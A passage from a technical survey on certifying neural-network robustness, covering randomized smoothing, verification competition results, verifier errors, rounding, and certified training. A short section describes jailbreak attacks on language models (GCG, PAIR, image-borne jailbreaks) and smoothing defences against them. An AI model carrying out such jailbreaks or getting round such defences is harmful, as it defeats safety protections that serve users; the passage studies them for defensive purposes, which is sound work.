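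All these radii cover only small changes to an image. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 can alter one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) concludes that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

### Language models

Text consists of discrete tokens, so adding Gaussian noise to a prompt has no clear meaning, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. A defence called SmoothLLM instead makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses show a jailbreak, in which the prompt bypasses the model's safety rules.

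*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal SmoothLLM certificate. If each altered copy of the prompt has a probability q of not causing a jailbreak, the defence's chance of success is the probability that at least half of N independent copies are safe. With q = 0.8 and ten copies, this chance is about 99%.

The certificate derives q, rather than measuring it, from the assumption that the attacker's text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. This is a limitation because the guarantee then depends on a property of the attack, whereas the Gaussian theorem covers every perturbation within the radius. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested the assumption on two kinds of attack, GCG and PAIR, and found that success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. It proposed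 a weaker condition, under which an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and derived new bounds from measured data. These bounds are more realistic but still depend on the attacks tested.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general. It also applies its own defence to closed-source models, using only their inputs and outputs.

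Images and numerical data fit the original theorem better. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies vision-language models, which answer questions about images, against jailbreaks hidden in the image. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the text of the question. The paper also studies how the radius depends on the number of samples, because generating 100,000 answers for one certificate would take too long.

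*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to numerical features of network traffic. The classifier's accuracy under attack was higher than its certified accuracy. However, the attacks were limited by ℓ∞ distance, while the certificates used the same number as an ℓ2 radius, so they do not cover all of these attacks. The paper presents the comparison as a consistency check, not a proof.

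### Guarantees about averages and fractions

Other methods sample a different quantity, and their guarantees hold only for that quantity. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares, so certifying a new image no longer takes thousands of runs. It then corrects the predictions with conformal calibration, which uses a separate set of examples to control how often the corrected values are wrong on similar inputs. The developers of the verification tool NNV describe another conformal method in their contribution to Kaulen and colleagues. It handles larger networks than their exact analysis but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Standard conformal guarantees are averages over inputs like those in the calibration set, so they can fail for inputs an attacker has chosen.

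A simpler guarantee limits the fraction of perturbations that are harmful, meaning that they change the network's decision. If 100,000 random perturbations of a given size all leave the decision unchanged, then with 99.9% confidence fewer than 0.007% of such perturbations are harmful. This is useful when the only threat is accidental noise, but an attacker can choose one of the harmful perturbations. In the invented network, fewer than one in 10²⁸ perturbations in the ball of radius 5 are harmful, yet the shortest harmful one has a length of only 1.15. Webb and colleagues developed a more efficient way to estimate such small fractions in 2019, but Cohen and colleagues decided against using it for smoothing because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee.

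Li, Chen (a co-author of CLEVER) and Ho introduced GREAT Score in 2023. It averages over images instead of perturbations. It draws images from a generative model and, for each one, measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct class exceeds its confidence in the strongest rival. It counts negative differences as zero and multiplies the result by √(π/2), about 1.25. Li, Chen and Ho present the average as a lower bound on the mean ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example across all images the generator can produce.

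The scores lie between 0 and 1.25, so their average has a valid confidence limit. With 10,000 images, the sample average is less than about 0.03 above the true average with 99.9% confidence. The average is weaker evidence about distance, because multiplying all of a network's logits by a large number pushes the score of every correctly classified image towards 1.25 without moving the decision boundary. The average can therefore bound a distance only if something also limits how quickly the classifier's confidence changes. Even then, it would not give a safe radius for any individual image.

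## What certification costs as networks grow, and how far to trust the tools

The number of noisy copies that smoothing needs does not depend on the size of the network. For methods that analyse the network itself, running time can grow much faster than the network does, and some of this growth is probably unavoidable for exact answers.

### Worst-case results and individual networks

In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, because it only requires running the network on it. But a fast method that always finds a counterexample, or shows that none exists, would also give fast solutions to every other problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

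SAT ReLU, a set of test questions that Kaulen and colleagues describe, clearly shows the link to other hard problems by turning logic puzzles into networks. Solving such a puzzle means setting each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "a or b or not c" can become the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so a second output can rule out values in between. An input that makes all these terms zero solves the puzzle, and a proof that no such input exists shows that the puzzle has no solution.

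If hard puzzles have no fast general method, every complete verifier takes impractically long on some networks, and every fast, sound verifier fails to certify some robust inputs. The theorem does not identify these networks, and a given network may be easy. For example, if every ReLU stays either active or inactive throughout the region, the network is linear there and a single backward pass gives the exact answer. In 2025, three verifiers settled even the puzzle networks tested, all 100 of which had at most 100 variables.

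Jordan and Dimakis show that even approximating the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is as hard as approximating the size of a graph's largest independent set, a set of points with no two connected. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles in less than exponential time. The theorem covers the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and deterministic algorithms, so it does not strictly apply to a randomized method such as CLEVER. They note that mixed-integer solvers usually run far faster than the worst case, but they do not expect their own exact method to scale to the largest image classifiers.

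### Results from the annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests how well verifiers work in practice. In 2025 the organisers ran seven tools on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Each team chose one of three types of server. One had 64 virtual processor cores, and the other two had fewer cores and a graphics card. Each question consisted of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark could total at most six hours.

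A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout earned nothing. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters.

α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the regular track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. That is 95%, but 1,080 of the questions came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and 128 hidden units.

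*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition held in Lisbon in July 2026, which had 13 tools from 11 teams. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular-track questions, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

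These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

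The percentages depend heavily on how the proposers chose the questions. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the three benchmarks in the middle rows and left out images that simple linear bounds could already certify, so those percentages cover only the harder images. VGG-16 had only 18 questions, and some of them allowed changes to just one pixel. At least some benchmarks used different questions in the two years, so the rise on CIFAR-100 may not come entirely from a better tool.

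Counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, runs a PGD attack and then α-CROWN, without case splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

### Why size alone does not set the difficulty

α,β-CROWN settled every verification question about VGG-16 but only slightly more than three-fifths of those about the small transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters. The number of parameters mainly determines how long each bound takes to compute, while the number of bounds a verifier needs depends on other factors.

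#### Uncertain units

A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region adds no cases. The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how many units lack this property. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is exactly z. A designer can replace this unit with

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which also equals z. Both new units can change state, and at z = 2 the linear lower bound is now 1.5 instead of 2, whatever slopes the verifier chooses. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites networks on this principle, making stable units unstable without changing the network's outputs. Its developers use it to make old benchmarks difficult again. On their 2026 set, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 questions, but NNV settled only 48%.

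#### Input dimension

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead of the units. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, but doing so for a CIFAR-10 image gives 2³⁰⁷². The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs and 300 hidden units. Verifying them originally took anywhere from seconds to days. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

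#### Radius and training

A larger radius makes more units uncertain in a given network, but training can more than offset this. Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained for certification. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
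| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger radius, 8/255, had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, probably because training for the larger radius leaves fewer uncertain units. They were also much less accurate. Widening the networks more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made almost no difference at 8/255.

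Timeouts can leave a comparison between networks undecided. At 2/255, the standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide one, but if every image that timed out were robust, the true figures would be about 73% for the standard network and 75% for the wide one. Across all six networks, the runs that timed out used about 35 days of computing time.

### Attention and language models

Transformers are hard to certify with either main kind of proof. Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant because the input determines both the weight each token receives and the values averaged with those weights.

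A small example makes this concrete. Let the tokens be three single numbers, q, t and −t, and let all the learned weights equal 1. The output at the first token is an average of the three numbers, in which each number v has a weight proportional to e^(qv). At q = 0 all the weights are equal and the output is zero. The slope of the output with respect to q at that point is

(1 + 2t²)/3.

This is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit, so no single constant covers all inputs. Pixel values and word embeddings are bounded in practice, so the constant is finite for a particular model, but it can still be far too large for a useful certificate.

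Bound propagation avoids this problem by working within a small region. But attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and a verifier loses information when it bounds them separately. For example, if y lies between −1 and 1, then y · y lies between 0 and 1, but multiplying the two intervals gives −1 to 1. Bounding the softmax function adds further error.

The transformers in the competition are therefore tiny. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The radius is 1/255, a single brightness step. Another benchmark, cGAN, has some networks with larger vision transformers, but only five input values can vary.

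SafeNLP applies verification to a small text classifier, not to a language model. Its developers reworded sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and used a separate model to turn each version into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the versions of each sentence. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover the model that produces the numbers, and a new wording can fall outside the box. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence.

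None of the benchmarks with a published description requires a proof about a large language model. NeuralSAT's developers have begun working toward such proofs with a method called ZonoGPT. For now, guarantees for these models come from smoothing, and they either depend on assumptions about the attack or cover only changes to an accompanying image.

### Cost per input

The example times in this table come from different networks and machines, so the amount of work is the better basis for comparison.

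| Method | Work for one input | Example time | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 512,000 gradients for each rival class | 42 minutes per class (ResNet-50) | Estimate with no stated error probability |
| Linear bound propagation | Backward passes for every layer | 0.6 seconds (CIFAR-10 network) | Proof or no answer |
| Complete verification | Up to twice as many cases for each uncertain unit | From about 2 seconds (ACAS Xu) to over 1,000 (CIFAR-10) | Proof or counterexample, if it finishes |
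| Randomised smoothing | 100,000 runs of the base model | 110 seconds (ImageNet) | Guarantee with a stated error probability, for the smoothed classifier only |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | One forward pass | Same as an ordinary prediction | Proof, often with a small radius |

CLEVER takes more work than smoothing and supports a weaker claim. Its remaining advantage is that it applies to the original network, without added noise or special training.

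Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification is too slow for real-time use on networks large enough to be of interest, and that even the faster incomplete verifiers are not yet quick enough. They favour Lipschitz-bounded networks, which need no separate verification program. Most of the work in this approach happens during training, so it does not help someone who needs to certify an existing network.

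### Wrong verdicts

A program can contain errors even when the proof method it implements is sound. The 2025 organisers found wrong answers from several tools, and the number of wrong answers depended on how strictly they checked counterexamples. Under the exact rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when the organisers ran the network. A second rule allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The counts cover the regular track and include missing counterexamples.

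| Tool | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance was necessary because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Accepting more counterexamples also exposed more false proofs. CIFAR-100 had 200 questions, and under the exact rule NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have received credit for contradictory answers on at least 19 questions. With the tolerance, the organisers penalised NNV 19 times there. One of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

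SobolBox has the same weakness as CLEVER. It samples the network's outputs, refines the extreme values it finds, and reports a property as proved if none of them violates it. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound. On safeNLP, 403 of its 816 reported proofs were wrong under the rule with the tolerance.

The organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the published counts of false proofs are minimums. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about small vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT received no penalty there, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs. The organisers penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks, so its transformer results need independent confirmation.

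Questions with known answers avoid this dependence on other tools. SAT ReLU is one source, with 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that do not. The α,β-CROWN team built another, SoundnessBench, by training networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. All 50 of its questions in 2025 had a counterexample, so every reported proof was false. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12, and all 30 earned points under the exact rule. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. In 2026 SoundnessBench also included provable questions, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the year on that benchmark.

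The 2026 organisers fixed the software for checking counterexamples and required every input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output missed the required limit by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample could not disprove another tool's proof. Five of the 13 tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, received no penalties in the regular track. Agate received 955, most of the total, after a late bug corrupted its counterexamples, and NeuralSAT received 94.

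Checking a result with a second verifier is sensible, especially if the two verifiers share little code. Agreement between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same library to compute bounds.

### Rounding errors

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics cards and processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can produce slightly different outputs for the same input. Near a decision boundary, that difference can change the predicted class.

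Rounding can make a verifier's bounds slightly too favourable, and it can make the deployed network compute a different function from the one the verifier analysed. A verifier can prevent the first error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they make no such claim for graphics cards, which the tool uses for large networks.

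Accounting for the second error requires a limit on how far the deployed network's outputs can differ from the exact ones. If rounding can change the margin by at most 0.001, proving that the margin exceeds 0.001 is enough, but proving only that it is positive is not. No choice of reference software removes this difficulty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the competition's fixed environment makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that its own output is also rounded.

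### Proofs that others can check

A user can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a verdict of "robust" is much harder to check because it may rest on a search through millions of cases. Several research groups are therefore developing verifiers that also output their proofs. Requiring such proofs is a long-term goal of the competition.

A branch-and-bound proof can be a list of cases that together cover the whole region, with multipliers that establish the bound for each case. In the earlier β-CROWN example, a large enough β proved that two unit states could not occur together. Finding a suitable β may take a long search, but checking it takes only a few additions and multiplications. A small, separate program can check the proof in exact arithmetic, so the user no longer has to trust the verifier's search or its rounding.

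Even a checked proof applies only to the network in the file, which may differ from the rounded version in use. The proof can also be extremely long. Deciding whether an input is vulnerable is NP-complete, so every vulnerable input has a counterexample that is quick to check, but most researchers doubt that every robust input has a short proof.

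## Using scores and certificates to guide retraining

The safe radius at an input is the margin divided by L, the steepest slope of the margin nearby. Retraining can enlarge the radius by raising the margin, lowering the slope, or both. A larger margin does not help if the slope grows by the same factor or more.

The data also limit how far the radii can grow. If a network correctly classifies two inputs of different classes that are a distance D apart, their radii can't add up to more than D, because no point can belong to both classes. Enlarging one radius may therefore shrink another. In the two-unit network from earlier sections, changing the constant in the margin from 3 to 4 raises the radius at (0.5, 0) from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the radius at (3, 0), on the other side of the boundary, from 1.5 to 1.

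### A loop for finding and repairing weak points

No published study appears to have trained a network directly to raise its CLEVER score, so using the score this way is still a proposal. The closest example is *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), whose DeepSensor method generates test images aimed at neurons that strongly influence the loss. Retraining on these images raised the CLEVER score by 0.12 on average, almost three times as much as retraining on images from rival methods, and lowered the success rate of attacks about 1.6 times as much. The study used CLEVER only to measure the result. A CLEVER score doesn't certify anything, although the paper describes the gain as one in certified robustness.

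A developer could use the score to guide retraining as follows:

1. Split the labelled data into a training set, a diagnostic set and a final test set, and leave the test set alone until the end.
2. Compute the CLEVER score against the runner-up class for each correctly classified diagnostic image, and record the margin and the estimated L separately. With 50 batches per image, 1,000 images would take ResNet-50 about three days on the graphics card used in 2018.
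3. Group the results by class and by rival class, and look for groups with low scores.
4. Retrain with a change that addresses the cause.
5. Compare the old and new networks on the final test set, using methods that played no part in the retraining. AutoAttack can reveal remaining weaknesses, and a verifier can supply proofs if the network is small enough.

Recording the margin and L separately helps with step 4. Suppose a typical class has a margin of 4 and an L of 5, which gives a radius of 0.8. Two weak classes both have a radius of 0.2, but one has a margin of 1 and an L of 5, while the other has a margin of 4 and an L of 20. The class with the small margin may need more or cleaner training images. The class with the large L is a better candidate for a sensitivity penalty or for training on attacked images.

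Chance can make this loop look more successful than it is. Some images fall in the lowest group partly because their estimates happened to come out low, and those scores will tend to rise next time even if nothing has improved. Comparing the network with a second copy, retrained for equally long without the change, helps control for this.

Putting the CLEVER score into the training loss would take far too much computation. Even with 50 batches, scoring one image against one rival class takes 51,200 gradients, so scoring every training image once this way would take as many gradients as 51,200 ordinary passes through the training set. Researchers have used much simpler measures of sensitivity instead.

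### Penalising steep slopes

Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty on the slopes of the margins to the usual training loss. For n training images x_i and K classes, their cross-Lipschitz regulariser is

Ω(f) = (1/(nK²)) · Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂²,

where l and m each run over all the classes. Training then minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus λΩ(f), and the developer chooses λ. With two classes, Ω is half the average squared gradient norm of the margin. For the linear margin with weights (3, 4), it is 12.5.

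Cross-entropy falls as the correct class's logit rises above the others, so minimizing it favors large margins, but the penalty raises the loss when those margins come from steep slopes. Both terms depend only on differences between logits, so adding the same function to every logit changes neither. A limit on each logit's slope lacks this property and can restrict changes that don't affect any decision.

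The results were clearest on MNIST. Networks with one hidden layer trained with this method had larger guaranteed radii and withstood larger attacks than those trained with weight decay or dropout, and their test error was similar or lower. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. For one handwritten 1, the attack needed an ℓ2 change of 2.6 to change the label, compared with 1.2 under weight decay and 1.1 under dropout. The changed image lay between a 1 and an 8, so the new label was reasonable.

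On CIFAR-10, the penalty gave low test error and good resistance to attack when training also included randomly altered images, but the guarantees were not significantly better. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that the simple network was too inaccurate for the penalty to help. On German traffic signs, dropout gave much better predictions than the penalty and similar resistance to attack.

They also tried the penalty on a 32-layer residual network. Attacks on CIFAR-10 images then needed changes two to three times as large as under weight decay or dropout, but accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. They had no guarantee for deep networks, so the evidence for this result comes from a single attack method, which treats the network as roughly linear near the input. Smoother gradients at the training images could make that attack less effective without moving the nearest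 decision boundary.

The penalty measures slopes only at the training images, so it can miss steeper slopes away from them. In the invented network from the section on misleading scores, the slope is 0.4 at the input and 10.4 beyond a distance of 1. The penalty depends only on the 0.4, so training could reduce that slope further without changing the steeper one.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* removes some of the kinks that make networks hard to verify. It starts with an adversarially trained network and finds unstable ReLUs that have a wide range of inputs and large weights to the next layer. It replaces them with linear functions with trainable slope and offset, then continues adversarial training. This lowered the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant to a level comparable to networks trained for certification.

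The paper also states that replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 can't raise the local Lipschitz constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is a counterexample. It equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Replacing the ReLU in the second term with a line of slope 0.5 changes the function to ReLU(x) + 0.5x, which has a slope of 1.5 for positive x. The developer therefore needs to measure the constant, or compute a proven bound on it, after the change.

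### Choosing which examples to attack

Adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack on every training image at every step. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, save time by attacking only the images around which the network seems least stable. Their method, AGAT, creates an altered version x̃ of each image x by flipping, cropping or partly erasing it in ways that should not change its class. It then computes the score

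‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖₂ / (‖x − x̃‖₂ + η),

where f gives all the logits and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In each batch, AGAT runs PGD on the 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores and trains on the rest unmodified. These are the CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Images attacked in training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
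| All | 73.9% | 36.1% | 18.7 min |
| 20%, chosen by AGAT | 74.4% | 38.5% | 16.1 min |
| 20%, chosen by margin | 73.6% | 31.9% | 99.9 min |
| 20%, chosen at random | 71.4% | 32.0% | – |

The gain over random selection suggests that the stability score contains useful information. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, AGAT also did better than attacking every image, and on MNIST it did almost as well.

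The comparison with full adversarial training is less convincing. The adversarially trained network that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 kept 47% accuracy at almost the same limit, well above both figures here, although the networks differed. Asante and colleagues also tested robustness only with PGD, the attack they had used in training. A test with AutoAttack would show whether the gain extends to other attacks.

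AGAT's reported time saving over full adversarial training was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. This difference is hard to explain, because the two datasets have the same number of training images, all the same size. AGAT took about 16 minutes on each, but full adversarial training took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100.

Asante and colleagues prove that their score can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant of f if the altered image lies within the region. A high score then shows that the network is steep somewhere in the region, but a low score doesn't rule out steepness. However, flipping a photograph usually moves it far outside the attacker's 8/255 region, so the steep part may be out of reach. These weaknesses are tolerable in a method that only chooses training examples, because a poor choice wastes effort but doesn't create a false certificate.

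### How training can exploit an estimate

Training a network directly on an estimated score is riskier than training it on a proven bound. Optimisation can raise the score by making the estimate less accurate, which can be easier than making the network more robust.

For example, suppose the invented network has a margin of 2 at the input and a slope of 0.8 up to a distance of 1. Beyond that, a hidden neuron adds 10 to the slope. CLEVER's samples almost never activate that neuron, so the score is 2/0.8 = 2.5. If training halves the initial slope to 0.4, the score doubles to 5, but the true distance to the decision boundary rises by only 4%, from 1.11 to 1.15.

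Gradient masking can produce an even larger false gain. Gradient descent may not produce an exact staircase like Goodfellow's, because the gradient on a perfectly flat step is zero, but it can produce units that saturate near the data.

The same problem can arise without training on the score. If a developer trains 20 versions of a network and keeps the one with the highest score, that version may be the most robust, or it may be the one for which sampling underestimated L the most. Underestimating L inflated the score of the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs in the 2018 experiments.

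Repeating CLEVER does not expose this kind of error, so the final test in the retraining loop uses different methods. The developer should also avoid running that test after every round, because choosing the version that withstands a particular attack makes that attack a training target too.

### Training on a proven bound

Certified training avoids the problem by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss at an input, which is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. Bound propagation computes this upper bound, which can't understate the worst case. An attack finds one perturbation, so its loss is only a lower bound.

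With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for a margin g is ln(1 + e^(−g)). For the two-unit network at (0.5, 0), with each coordinate free to change by up to 0.25, the figures are:

| How one obtains the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified input | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Weak attack that only reaches x₁ = 0.65 | 1.7 | 0.168 |
| True worst case | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Interval bounds | 1.0 | 0.313 |

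Adversarial training minimises the loss that the attack finds, and that loss can fall while the true worst-case loss stays high. The interval loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so if training reduces it to 0.1, the worst-case loss is at most 0.1 too. The bound holds for any weights, so the developer can use the same method for training and evaluation, provided the test images are new.

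In 2018 Wong and Kolter trained networks this way, using the linear bounds they had derived from the dual of a linear programme. Every permitted choice of the dual variables gives a valid bound, so training can improve the bound without solving the programme exactly. But the method must compute limits for every hidden unit at every training step, which makes it slow for large networks.

Gowal et al. and Mirman et al. both used intervals to train networks the same year. Their training methods compute the lowest margin over each rival class that the intervals allow, put these margins into the cross-entropy loss, and adjust the weights by ordinary backpropagation. Computing the intervals takes only about as much work as running the network twice.

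#### Why looser bounds can train better

Interval bounds are usually looser than linear ones, but networks trained with them tend to have higher certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarises two explanations from earlier research.

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter methods can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN's rule for choosing its lower line shows how a jump can arise. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and u, CROWN uses the flat line when u is 0.99, which gives a lower limit of 0 for the output. When u is 1.01, it switches to the line through the origin with slope 1, and the limit drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore change the loss sharply, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. Interval limits change continuously, but Fast-Lin's lines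 do too, so discontinuity can't be the whole explanation.

Mao and colleagues found that interval training changes the network itself, so that interval bounds become tighter on it. In the two-unit network, intervals are loose because x₂ raises one sum and lowers the other. Suppose that training removes x₂ from both units and leaves

g(x) = 3 − 2·ReLU(x₁).

Interval bounds then give the exact lowest margin, 2 − 2ε. The certified radius at (0.5, 0) doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the true distance to the decision boundary was always 1. Training on a tighter bound would push the network less strongly toward a simpler form, because linear bounds already certified a radius of 0.75.

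The simpler network can no longer use x₂, which may matter for other inputs. Interval training makes networks easy to verify by removing combinations of weights that could have improved their accuracy.

#### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods reduce this pressure by combining intervals with attacks:

- SABR finds an adversarial point and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it, inside the permitted region.
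- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP computes a loss from an attack and another from intervals, then takes a weighted average.

None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case, so a low training loss no longer certifies robustness. The developer has to run a separate verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, on every image after training. The final certificates are still as reliable because the verifier has to prove each one.

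Melis and colleagues add a teacher. They first train a network adversarially, then train a student with the same architecture on the loss

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the unmodified image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · interval loss.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The attack targets the student, and α sets the weight of the interval loss. The method is called AD-CERT.

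The teacher also changes the margin that the student is trained to reach. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows. But if the teacher gives the correct class 90% and a rival 5%, the divergence is smallest when the student's logits for those classes differ by ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The loss doesn't reward a larger margin than that, which may make it easier to combine with interval bounds.

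Training the student on attacked images is essential. In a test without the interval loss, students trained to match the teacher only on unmodified images had slightly higher ordinary accuracy than the teacher, but their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.5%, compared with the teacher's 42.5%. Students trained to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images kept 41.6%.

The balance between the two parts also matters. On TinyImageNet, lowering α raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

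These are the results on CIFAR-10 for the ℓ∞ norm. CC-DIST is De Palma's method, which copies the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities.

| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
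| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At a radius of 2/255, combining attacks with interval bounds in training raised both ordinary and certified accuracy by about ten percentage points. At 8/255, all the refinements since plain interval training raised certified accuracy by only about half a point, though ordinary accuracy rose by more. SortNet, whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant, did much better at this radius.

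Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT's certified accuracy as the best among ReLU networks, but its lead over De Palma's published CC-DIST result at 2/255 is 0.48 percentage points, or 48 images in 10,000. The gap was more than five points when Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST, but they used a different teacher and settings chosen for AD-CERT, so the published result is the fairer comparison. The standard 2/255 network in the 2026 verification competition also did better than AD-CERT on both measures, with 83.54% ordinary and 66.04% certified accuracy.

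### Building the limit into the network

A Lipschitz-bounded network needs no separate verifier because its architecture fixes the Lipschitz constant L in advance. If every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, dividing the margin from one ordinary prediction by √2 gives the certified ℓ2 radius. For example, a margin of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.35.

Orthogonal weight matrices keep the product of the layer norms from being as loose as it is in ordinary networks. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and then

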